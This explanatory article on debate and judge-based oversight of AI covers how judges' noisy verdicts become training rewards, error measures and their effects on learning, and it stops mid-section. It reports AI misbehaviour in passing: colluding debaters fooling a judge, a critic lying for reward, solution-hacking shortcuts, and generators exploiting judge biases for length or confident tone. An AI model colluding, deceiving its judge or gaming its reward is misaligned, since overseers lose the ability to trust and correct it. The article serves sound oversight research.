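# Noisy verdicts in debate and judge-based oversight of AI

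## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

Judge-based oversight is a way of training AI models on tasks where no program can check whether the result is right. A judge, either a person or another, usually weaker model, accepts or rejects the model's output, and developers train the model to produce more of what the judge accepts. In debate, a variant that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), another model first argues against the output, which is meant to help the judge decide more accurately. Both are approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Judges make some mistakes at random and others consistently on certain kinds of output, and training rewards the outputs they wrongly accept as well as those they rightly accept.

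The generator is the model whose output is being judged. Some papers call it the proposer, the policy or Alice. The critic, also called Bob, is the model that looks for faults in that output. The verdict is the judge's decision.

### Outputs that nobody can check

For some language model tasks, a program can compute the reward by running code against tests or comparing the final answer with an answer key. A research plan can't be scored this way. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write plans for research goals extracted from published papers. One goal is to build an automated framework that keeps rewriting the documentation of software tools until language models can use the tools well. Ideally, each plan would be checked by carrying it out and looking at the results. In medicine, no simulator is good enough for that,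 and testing a half-trained model's flawed plans in the real world would be wasteful and possibly unethical. Even in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer, the AI agents of the time struggled to execute them.

Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model from before this training as the judge, and gave it ten requirements that another model had drawn from the original paper. The judge looks for faults in the part of the plan that addresses each requirement, and the plan's score is the share of requirements without a fault. In a later study that took 225 hours, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. This is decent evidence that the scores rewarded better plans, although the experts, like the judge, assessed the plans without seeing them carried out.

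A long proof differs because it is either right or wrong, but the reader may be unable to tell which. Irving and his co-authors imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. A similar case arose in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies modern physics, in 1,147 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company withheld the text while a committee of five physicists, who first wanted to be convinced of the proof, decided what to do with it. Earlier that month OpenAI had released 722 AI-written preprints. It withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

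Proof assistants, programs that verify a proof once someone has translated it into a formal language, help only partly with this, because someone still has to read the paper to check that the translation matches it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the machine-checked version of another OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper.

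Training needs a great many verdicts, and people read slowly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too much for a person to judge quickly. They expect developers to use the current generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules and audit the results. They also point out that judges are needed for much more than research plans, since tests can show that a program works but can hardly show that another programmer could maintain it.

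### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning needs only a number for each output. Developers give the model a question and have it write several answers. They score each answer, then adjust the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and repeat this over many questions. The method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the scores come from an AI judge, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when they come from an automatic check against the correct answer.

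In a common version, which Goel and colleagues used, each answer competes with the other answers to the same question. The developers of *PaperGym* (2026), another system for training models to write research plans, take each answer's score, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four plans meet four, six, six and eight of ten requirements. Their scores are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The first plan gets a value of −1.4, the middle two get 0 and the last gets +1.4, so the update pushes the model away from the first plan and towards the last.

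This formula uses only the judge's score, not the plan's true quality. Adding 0.1 to every score in the group changes nothing, because the average rises by the same amount, but adding 0.1 only to the longer plans teaches the model to write longer plans. Goel and colleagues saw plans lengthen considerably in early runs. They attributed this partly to AI judges' known preference for longer text and partly to the fact that a longer plan is more likely to touch every requirement. They responded with a strict length limit.

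### Four protocols

The simplest arrangement is direct judging, in which the generator and the judge are the only participants and only the generator receives a reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, uses this arrangement with mathematics problems. The generator reasons in private and then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. The judge reads the problem and the visible solution and rules on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The experimenters ask the judge eight times, and the generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75.

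In consultancy, one model argues for an answer with no opponent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge sees a question with two possible answers, reads the consultant's argument, asks probing questions for a fixed number of rounds and then picks an answer. The consultant tries to get its own answer picked, and in training it would earn the reward by succeeding. The researchers ran each question twice, assigning the consultant the right answer once and the wrong answer once. They meant this to simulate a worst case, and they concede that it probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

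In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would give anyway. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose this version for that reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, so a win over consultancy is stronger evidence for debate in their experiments than in those with assigned answers. Open consultancy is also close to ordinary use, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

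The third protocol adds a critic. The generator writes its solution as in direct judging. The critic sees the problem and the solution, but not the generator's private reasoning, and writes a critique. The judge then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and rules on the solution. If the generator's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. For example, if six of eight votes favor the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. In Kenton and Janzer's experiments, a single model plays both roles under different instructions, and the outputs from both roles update the same weights, while the judge's weights stay fixed.

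In debate with rebuttals, the generator replies to the critique, the judge reads the solution, critique and reply, and the reply earns the same reward as the solution. The 2024 experiments used a more symmetrical form, in which two debaters defended opposite answers, for three rounds by default, and the judge chose between them. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the solution, so both sides can be right.

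That last difference matters because a reward of 1 − r gives the critic as much for talking the judge out of a correct solution as for exposing a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, but its reward was still 1 − r.

### The hope behind debate

In the game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed while at OpenAI, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and neither is assigned the role of critic. A human judge reads the exchange and declares a winner. The judge may be told, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

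"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow this one line of dispute until they reach a point the judge can settle, so the judge never sees a full list of the merits of both places. If both agents are strong players, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

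The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, an agent that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win. Its authors hope that both agents will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither agent can improve on by changing only its own. They say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

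A refutation succeeds only if the judge recognises it, so the claim depends on an assumption about the judge. The judge must rule correctly on the small point where the dispute ends, but need not be able to answer the question or argue about it as well as the agents do. In the example of the long proof, one agent names the first line it considers false, the other defends that line, and they continue until a single inference remains. A judge unfamiliar with the objects in that inference may still see that its conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They admit that the proof example will make readers uneasy, and they do not settle whether people are good enough judges.

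Later work found two further conditions in the proposal. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras observe in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the original theory gave the honest debater an unrealistic amount of computing power. Irving and colleagues had also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Together with their central claim, this rule would make lying pointless for a perfect player. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, relaxed the rule.

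The 2018 paper reports one small test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest agent and a lying agent each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them, so the judge did not have to detect false evidence, which is the hardest part of judging a debate in words.

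With random pixels, the errors were spread fairly evenly across the digits, but the successful lies clustered on eights and nines. It was especially easy to pass a five off as an eight. The authors suspect this was because the rules let agents reveal only bright pixels, so an honest agent couldn't point to a dark spot where an eight would have been bright.

In the original game, neither agent has to lie, since both may defend the same answer. A critic that earns 1 − r lacks that option, because when the solution is correct, it gets reward only from mistaken votes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare their critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they consider the protocol to be working properly even when the critic lies, as long as the generator's first answer is correct.

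### Training with debate and deciding with it

They can hold that view because they use debate for training. After training, they discard the critic and the rebuttals and keep only the generator's first response. Irving and colleagues likewise planned to stop after the opening answers at test time. When someone uses debate to help make a single decision, such as whether to trust a particular answer, that person relies on the transcript, so a lying critic can do harm directly.

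Mistaken verdicts also do more damage in training than in a single decision. A judge with a weakness for confident prose gets a single decision wrong, but in training its verdicts make the model more likely to write confident prose, so the judge sees more of it in the next batch of outputs and in later ones. A judge's accuracy on the outputs of an untrained model may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy later in training.

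Most of the early experiments nevertheless tested single decisions. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and about five million model calls, but trained no models. They acknowledge that it is therefore a proxy for what they want to know, which is how models behave after training under the incentives of the debate game. The theory of debate predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters' training has converged. Their debaters had also already been trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. Two years later, Elasky and colleagues measured how accurately a judge labels answers but did not study the effects of training on those labels.

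Results about debate in training can also fail to carry over to debate used as a check on a model. Debate yields an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They think this is less likely when training starts from models too well-behaved to collude. Collusion is a serious problem for anyone using debate to check a model they already distrust.

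### Tasks with hidden answers

Counting a judge's mistakes requires knowing the right answers, which nobody does for the tasks that most need a judge. Experimenters therefore choose tasks with known correct answers (the ground truth) and keep those answers out of the training. Kenton and Janzer's team used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The generator learned only from the judge's votes, and the experimenters compared its final answers with the answer key. They also trained one generator directly on the key, using RLVR, as a rough upper limit on what a perfect judge could achieve.

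The judge has to be weaker than the generator for the test to resemble the supervision of more capable systems. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems with hidden test cases and 120 visual logic puzzles with hidden solutions. Their judge could solve about two thirds of the programming problems itself; the generator started slightly below that and soon passed it. In the pairing with the largest gap, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles and the debater 62.5%.

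With reading questions, experimenters create the gap by showing the debaters an article and the judge only the passages they quote. Irving and colleagues had suggested using an agent that knows more as a substitute for one that thinks better. The substitution is convenient, but it probably makes debate look more effective than it is. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Elasky and colleagues take this to suggest that part of the gain comes from fetching evidence rather than from better checking.

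Mathematics and code avoid that problem but share another, which is that their tasks are more clear-cut than many others. A competition problem has one right answer, and a wrong solution fails outright, whereas a research plan can be sound in most respects and weak in one, and two experts may disagree about which. The answer key also doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number by a faulty route counts as correct. A judge would need to catch that failure in a long proof, where the reasoning is the whole output. Elasky and colleagues call the transfer of their results to less clear-cut tasks a hypothesis. Brown-Cohen and Kenton chose competition mathematics largely because they could measure the outcome. For fuzzier tasks, they suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the ground truth. The measured error rate would then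 depend on that model's own mistakes.

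## The kinds of error in verdicts and how they are measured

A judge can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a false acceptance in which a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An AI judge accepted the claim without checking it, although the number factors as 23² × 1867. A human expert caught the error by doing the arithmetic. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that they rejected some correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because the solutions used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation.

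Either mistake can be random or consistent. An error is random if the same judge might judge correctly on a second attempt. If a judge votes eight times on a correct solution and accepts it six times, the two rejections are random errors. An error is consistent if the judge repeats it on outputs of a certain kind. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a test in which the judge model's answers served as the key for marking other models. The judge passed a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake itself, so a second vote would not correct the error.

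How developers run the judge affects which errors look random. Laddha and colleagues collected one-word verdicts with settings that always pick the most likely next token. A judge run this way gives the same verdict every time, so repeated runs don't reveal when two verdicts were almost equally likely.

### Where the errors come from

Sampling is the simplest source of random error. Language models normally pick each token at random, favoring the more probable ones, so a verdict can change from one run to the next. Training the judge also introduces randomness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges that differed only in the random seed. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 would mean identical errors and 0 unrelated ones.

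Many AI judges that compare two answers favour one position, such as the first. If the generator's answer always comes first, a bias towards that position consistently favours the generator. Hossain and colleagues shuffled the order separately for each pair, so the errors no longer favour one side, though the verdicts are still wrong as often.

AI judges also tend to prefer longer text, as shown by the length limit in Goel and colleagues' training on research plans. Tone and form can also influence their verdicts. Ren and colleagues report that their AI judge assessed whether a text looked like a derivation, while the human experts checked whether the model had carried out the important steps.

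Some errors come from gaps in the judge's ability, which clearer instructions won't fix. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it fitted, but never computed the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). To notice the omission, a judge has to know which other compounds matter and work out their mass fractions.

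A judge can know the subject and still apply the wrong standard if the criteria are vague. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to act as a lenient teacher who gives partial credit, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. When Phi-4-mini was told to be strict and reasoned at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% because it reasoned its way into rejecting correct answers. The instructions barely affected the strongest judges when they gave quick verdicts. For weaker judges, the balance between false acceptances and false rejections depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. Human judges also have biases, including their prior beliefs about the question.

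### The signal gap and other measures

Consider a judge that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 20% and its false acceptance rate is 30%. The signal gap, J, is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

J = acceptance rate of correct outputs − acceptance rate of wrong outputs = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones has a negative J. J matters for learning because, when the verdict is the reward, it is the average difference in reward between a correct output and a wrong one.

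A user can't tell from J alone how far to trust an accepted output, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are correct. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 outputs and half are correct. It accepts 400 correct outputs and 150 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted outputs are right. If only a tenth are correct, it accepts 80 correct outputs and 270 wrong ones, so just 23% of the accepted outputs are right. J is the same in both cases, but in the second the generator's tasks are harder and it gets fewer of them right.

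This is hard to see from plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, which falls only from 75% to 71%. A judge that rejected everything would score higher than the judge in the example on the second batch, at 90%, but its J would be 0. A generator could learn nothing from its verdicts because every output would get the same reward.

Two other common measures use the full table of outcomes. Let TP be the number of correct outputs that the judge accepts, FP the wrong outputs it accepts, TN the wrong outputs it rejects and FN the correct outputs it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth when both take the values 0 and 1:

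MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for acceptances and one for rejections:

Macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for acceptances and one for rejections. The first is high when most accepted outputs are correct and the judge accepts most correct outputs. The second is high when most rejected outputs are incorrect and the judge rejects most incorrect outputs. Both macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) give a low score to a judge that rejects everything, but they also change with the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct.

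| The example judge on 1,000 outputs | Half are correct | A tenth are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 150 of 500 | 270 of 900 |
| Accepted outputs that are right | 73% | 23% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 71% |
| J | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The choice of measure can change which judge a developer picks. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 clean responses. Judge B finds 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on accuracy (90% to 85%) and macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but A scores higher on Youden's J (0.61 to 0.49).

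Collot and colleagues prefer J because they want to compare models. If a share x of a model's outputs is correct, the judge accepts a share

y = (acceptance rate of correct outputs) × x + (acceptance rate of wrong outputs) × (1 − x)

so a difference between two models shrinks by exactly the factor J. With the example judge, models that are right 40% and 60% of the time receive acceptance rates of 50% and 60%, and a true gap of 20 points looks like 10. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge by J (or by balanced accuracy, a rescaled version of it) found the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation drew each judge's two acceptance rates at random between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than guessing. The margins may differ for realistic judges.

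J gives both error rates equal weight, whereas a safety team may care much more about false acceptances. It also doesn't distinguish random errors from consistent ones. Suppose two judges each accept 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. They have the same J even if one accepts any wrong output with a 30% chance, while the other always accepts wrong outputs written in a confident tone and rejects the rest. A model trained against the second judge can learn to write wrong outputs in that tone.

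### Small judges with the answer in front of them

*SLMJURY* (June 2026) is one of the larger measurements of judges' errors. Laddha and colleagues had 16 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, mark solutions to 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each question had two solutions, one from a strong model and one from a weaker model that was also among the 16 judges, so each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting. The judge saw the question, the solution and the reference answer. A program checked whether each verdict was right by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference.

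The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Among the three best judges, roughly 60 to 65% of the errors were false acceptances. That share understates the gap between the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, because the judges saw far more correct solutions than wrong ones. The two solvers' scores imply that about 68% of the solutions were correct. If so, Phi-4 accepted roughly 20% of the wrong solutions and rejected only about 6% of the correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.74.

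These judges had the answer key and only needed to compare final answers, so a judge without a key would probably do worse. There is also some reason to doubt the 60 to 65% figure. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, accounted for about three fifths of Phi-4's errors, and the best judges from two model families all scored between 79% and 80% on it. Laddha and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the difficulty of common-sense questions, but the judge could see the right letter. A fault in the program that extracts the solver's chosen letter could also explain the near-identical scores. If the program misread a correct choice as a wrong one, a judge that accepted it would be recorded as making a false acceptance. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that their program may misclassify some answers, though they expect this to affect only a small fraction.

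A judge's errors also vary with the task and with how long it reasons. When giving quick verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 95.9% of the time in mathematics and 58.7% of the time in general reasoning. Reasoning at length raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a test of pronoun reference, but it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 96% to 86% on altered school mathematics problems. In the second case, the judge tended to follow the solver's plausible steps to a wrong conclusion.

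### Solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut

The answer key in *SLMJURY* shows only whether the final answer is right. Ren and colleagues asked whether judges could tell how a model had reached a correct answer. In one of their problems, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until a sequence matched. The answer was right, but the model had skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Ren and colleagues call this solution hacking, which means guessing, searching, or checking a remembered answer in place of the step that matters.

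In the study, published in August 2026, three leading models audited the same 300 solutions under the same instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4% as shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. A developer who used GPT-5.2 would therefore conclude that shortcuts were almost twice as common. The instructions were partly responsible for this difference. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 flagged more solutions each time the rules became stricter, and that it flagged 73% of the examples with expert labels.

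To check the AI verdicts, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with one expert per solution and without seeing those verdicts. The final AI judge was a majority vote of the three models, except that no model voted on its own solutions. It missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts had confirmed (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%). If an unflagged solution counts as accepted, these percentages are the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, and J is about 0.44.

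This was hard to see from the totals, because the panel's misses and false alarms largely cancelled out. The experts flagged 35.2% of the solutions and the panel flagged 32.4%. In chemistry the two figures were 33.0% and 30.9%, yet the panel caught only 44% of the shortcuts that the experts found. A judge can therefore get the failure rate for a batch almost right while giving poor verdicts on individual outputs, which matters because training uses the individual verdicts.

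The expert labels also contain errors. The experts marked some cases as borderline, and about 3% of the sampled problems were faulty, with wrong reference answers or impossible conditions. Part of the measured disagreement therefore does not come from judge error, although this seems unlikely to explain most of the missed shortcuts.

### Estimating error without an answer key

Many research plans and long proofs have no answer key and no expert with time to check them. Developers can still learn something about a judge's errors in these cases, but each method misses some of them.

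Repeating a query measures a judge's random error. If the judge accepts an output on four runs out of eight, four of the eight verdicts are wrong whether or not the output is correct. A majority vote over repeated runs can also reduce random error. If a judge has an independent 30% chance of accepting a wrong output on each run, a majority vote over nine runs would accept only about 10% of wrong outputs. Voting would not help if the judge accepted the same 30% of wrong outputs every time, and repeated queries would not reveal this error because the verdicts would never vary.

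Comparing different judges can catch some consistent errors. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Gemini and GPT-5.2 flagged 26.4% and 46.4% of the same solutions, so they must have disagreed on at least 20% of them. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, which means at least one judge was wrong on 10% or more of the solutions. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning by working out every set of error rates logically compatible with a group's verdicts, including sets in which the judges' errors are correlated.

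Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence, because judges that share an error will agree on it. Gemini and Claude gave the same verdict on 92.5% of Ren and colleagues' shared sample. On the solutions with expert labels, the panel that included both models matched the experts only 75.4% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues measured how far judges share errors, using pairs of answers for which they had trusted labels. They summarise a group of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation ρ, by an effective number of independent judges:

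effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open models, with two kinds of prompt for each model, made errors with an average correlation of 0.21. Their effective number, meaning the number of independent judges that would carry as much evidence, was about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 and an effective number of 2.2 in a group of nine. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The effective number measures how much evidence the votes carry and does not predict how often the majority is right.

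The errors of better judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93% of the pairs in one collection, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding small open models to a group of leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, because the errors of strong and weak models were largely unrelated. However, it did not always produce the most accurate majority. Hossain and colleagues needed trusted labels to establish this, because counting agreements among the judges would not have shown which ones were mistaken.

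Discussion makes agreement even less informative. In one of Laddha and colleagues' experiments, three copies of Qwen3-4B, run with different amounts of randomness, criticised each other's verdicts until they agreed or ran out of rounds. When the copies initially disagreed, a correct copy abandoned its verdict after the others' criticism in 35 to 40% of cases.

Planted errors test for mistakes that a whole group of judges might share. An experimenter takes solutions known to be correct, puts a fault such as a flipped sign or a missing condition into half of them, and counts how many faulty ones the judge accepts. The share of unaltered solutions that the judge rejects is its false rejection rate. The method requires some verified solutions, and its result holds only for faults like the planted ones. A judge that catches every flipped sign may still accept the thallium solution, in which every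 calculation shown is right but necessary ones are missing. A generator trained against the judge may also produce faults that the experimenter never thought to plant.

Stand-in tasks with known answers, such as competition mathematics, let developers count errors directly, but the error rates may not transfer to research plans and long proofs. Three leading judges averaged 92% on one collection of answer pairs but 71% on another, which concerned safety. Rankings can also change between tasks, as when Phi-4 placed first of 16 judges at marking answers right or wrong but ninth at matching the scores that much larger models gave to whole conversations.

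Sometimes experts can check a few hundred outputs, though not the millions that training requires. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate the judge's two acceptance rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small expert-labelled set with a much larger pool of cheap AI verdicts. The basic correction rearranges Collot and colleagues' equation:

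true share correct = (share accepted − acceptance rate of wrong outputs) / J

If the example judge accepts 35% of a batch, the estimate is (0.35 − 0.30) / 0.5, or 10%. Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the inputs. With a J of 0.5, a two-point error in the accepted share becomes a four-point error in the estimate. Ren and colleagues made a related correction to the verdicts of an earlier, single AI judge, which raised their estimate of how often the three strongest models took shortcuts in chemistry from about 21% to about 38%.

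This kind of correction fixes the estimate for the batch but doesn't change the individual verdicts. It also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on new outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that these rates depend on which model is being judged. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The paper recommends calibrating each judge-model pair separately. The generator changes during training, so developers would need new expert labels as it improves.

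## What random errors do to the model being judged

Suppose for now that a judge's error rates stay fixed during training and that its errors are random, so it is equally likely to accept any wrong output and equally likely to reject any correct one. The generator can then learn from the verdicts even though many are wrong. The example judge accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so a correct output receives 0.5 more reward on average than a wrong one. This difference is the signal gap, J.

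If this judge is given one correct output and one wrong one, it accepts only the correct one 56% of the time and only the wrong one 6% of the time. Otherwise it gives both the same verdict. The difference between the two rates is again J.

Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change this. If half the outputs are correct, the average reward is 0.55, so correct outputs get 0.25 more than average and wrong ones get 0.25 less. With a perfect judge, both differences would be 0.5. In general, if a share x of the outputs is correct, correct outputs get J(1 − x) more than average and wrong ones get Jx less, both J times what a perfect judge would give. So on average, noisy verdicts push the generator in the right direction, but more weakly than a perfect judge would.

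### From error rates to a learning curve

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this reasoning to predict the whole course of training. They take one question at a time and follow p, the share of the generator's answers that are wrong. Their training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the common version of reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, σ. After that division, correct outputs score J/σ higher than wrong ones on average, and the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

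dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) enters twice. It enters once because the generator learns from the contrast between correct and wrong outputs, and there is little contrast when nearly all of them are of one kind. It enters again because the same push moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near a half. Learning is therefore fastest on questions that the generator answers correctly about half the time.

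The sign of J determines the direction of training:

- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness and the share only drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, the share of wrong answers rises towards one, and more training makes the generator worse.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning without changing where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Their equation gives that result when half the answers are wrong, but the delay is longer on harder questions. When 90% of answers are wrong, the model learns a little under a third as fast from the example judge as from a perfect one. A perfect judge accepts few answers in a group, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies those acceptances.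 The example judge's false acceptances outnumber its true ones and make σ larger, so the true ones are magnified less.

The delay also grows near the end of training if the judge sometimes rejects correct outputs. Under a perfect judge, the share of wrong answers after t training steps eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², but any rate of false rejections slows this to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then takes ten times as many steps in total, instead of about three times as many.

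Questions usually have several routes to a right answer and many to a wrong one, so Rad and colleagues also group answers by their line of reasoning. Even with a perfect judge, the correct line of reasoning that was most common at the start crowds out the other correct ones. Wrong answers disappear more slowly if they are spread over many different mistakes.

The analysis assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct, so the judge can't favor a particular style. It also assumes that the generator already answers correctly some of the time, because otherwise there would be no correct answers to reinforce. The equation describes the average effect of many small updates. Real training uses small groups of outputs, often eight, and fluctuates around that average.

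The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which is often added to the reward to discourage the generator from moving far from the model it started as. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the original model. If J is positive, the generator still ends up better than it began, but some errors remain, and more remain when noise weakens the signal.

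### Flipping verdicts on purpose

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which the researchers randomly flipped at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The researchers repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

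| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. Even a judge that rejected 70% of correct programs produced some improvement. The results are a weaker test of "rate, not fate", because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too short to show where accuracy would end up.

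The collapse at a J of −0.1 was also much more severe than the equation suggests, since such a weak signal should have made the model worse only slowly. The authors suspect that as the model got worse, it wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero. This would have added false rejections and lowered J further.

At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to the two rates at which errors shrink late in training, but those rates predict better results from the judge with no false rejections, which did worse. The σ in their equation explains the result better. The model began with about 13% of its answers correct. At that stage, a judge that never accepts a wrong answer accepts few answers, all of them correct, and dividing by σ magnifies the effect of those acceptances. By the equation, the model should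 at first learn more than twice as fast from this judge as from the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. The equation predicts the reverse once the model is right most of the time, so this experiment is weak evidence that false acceptances are always worse than false rejections when errors are random.

### When noise lowers the final result

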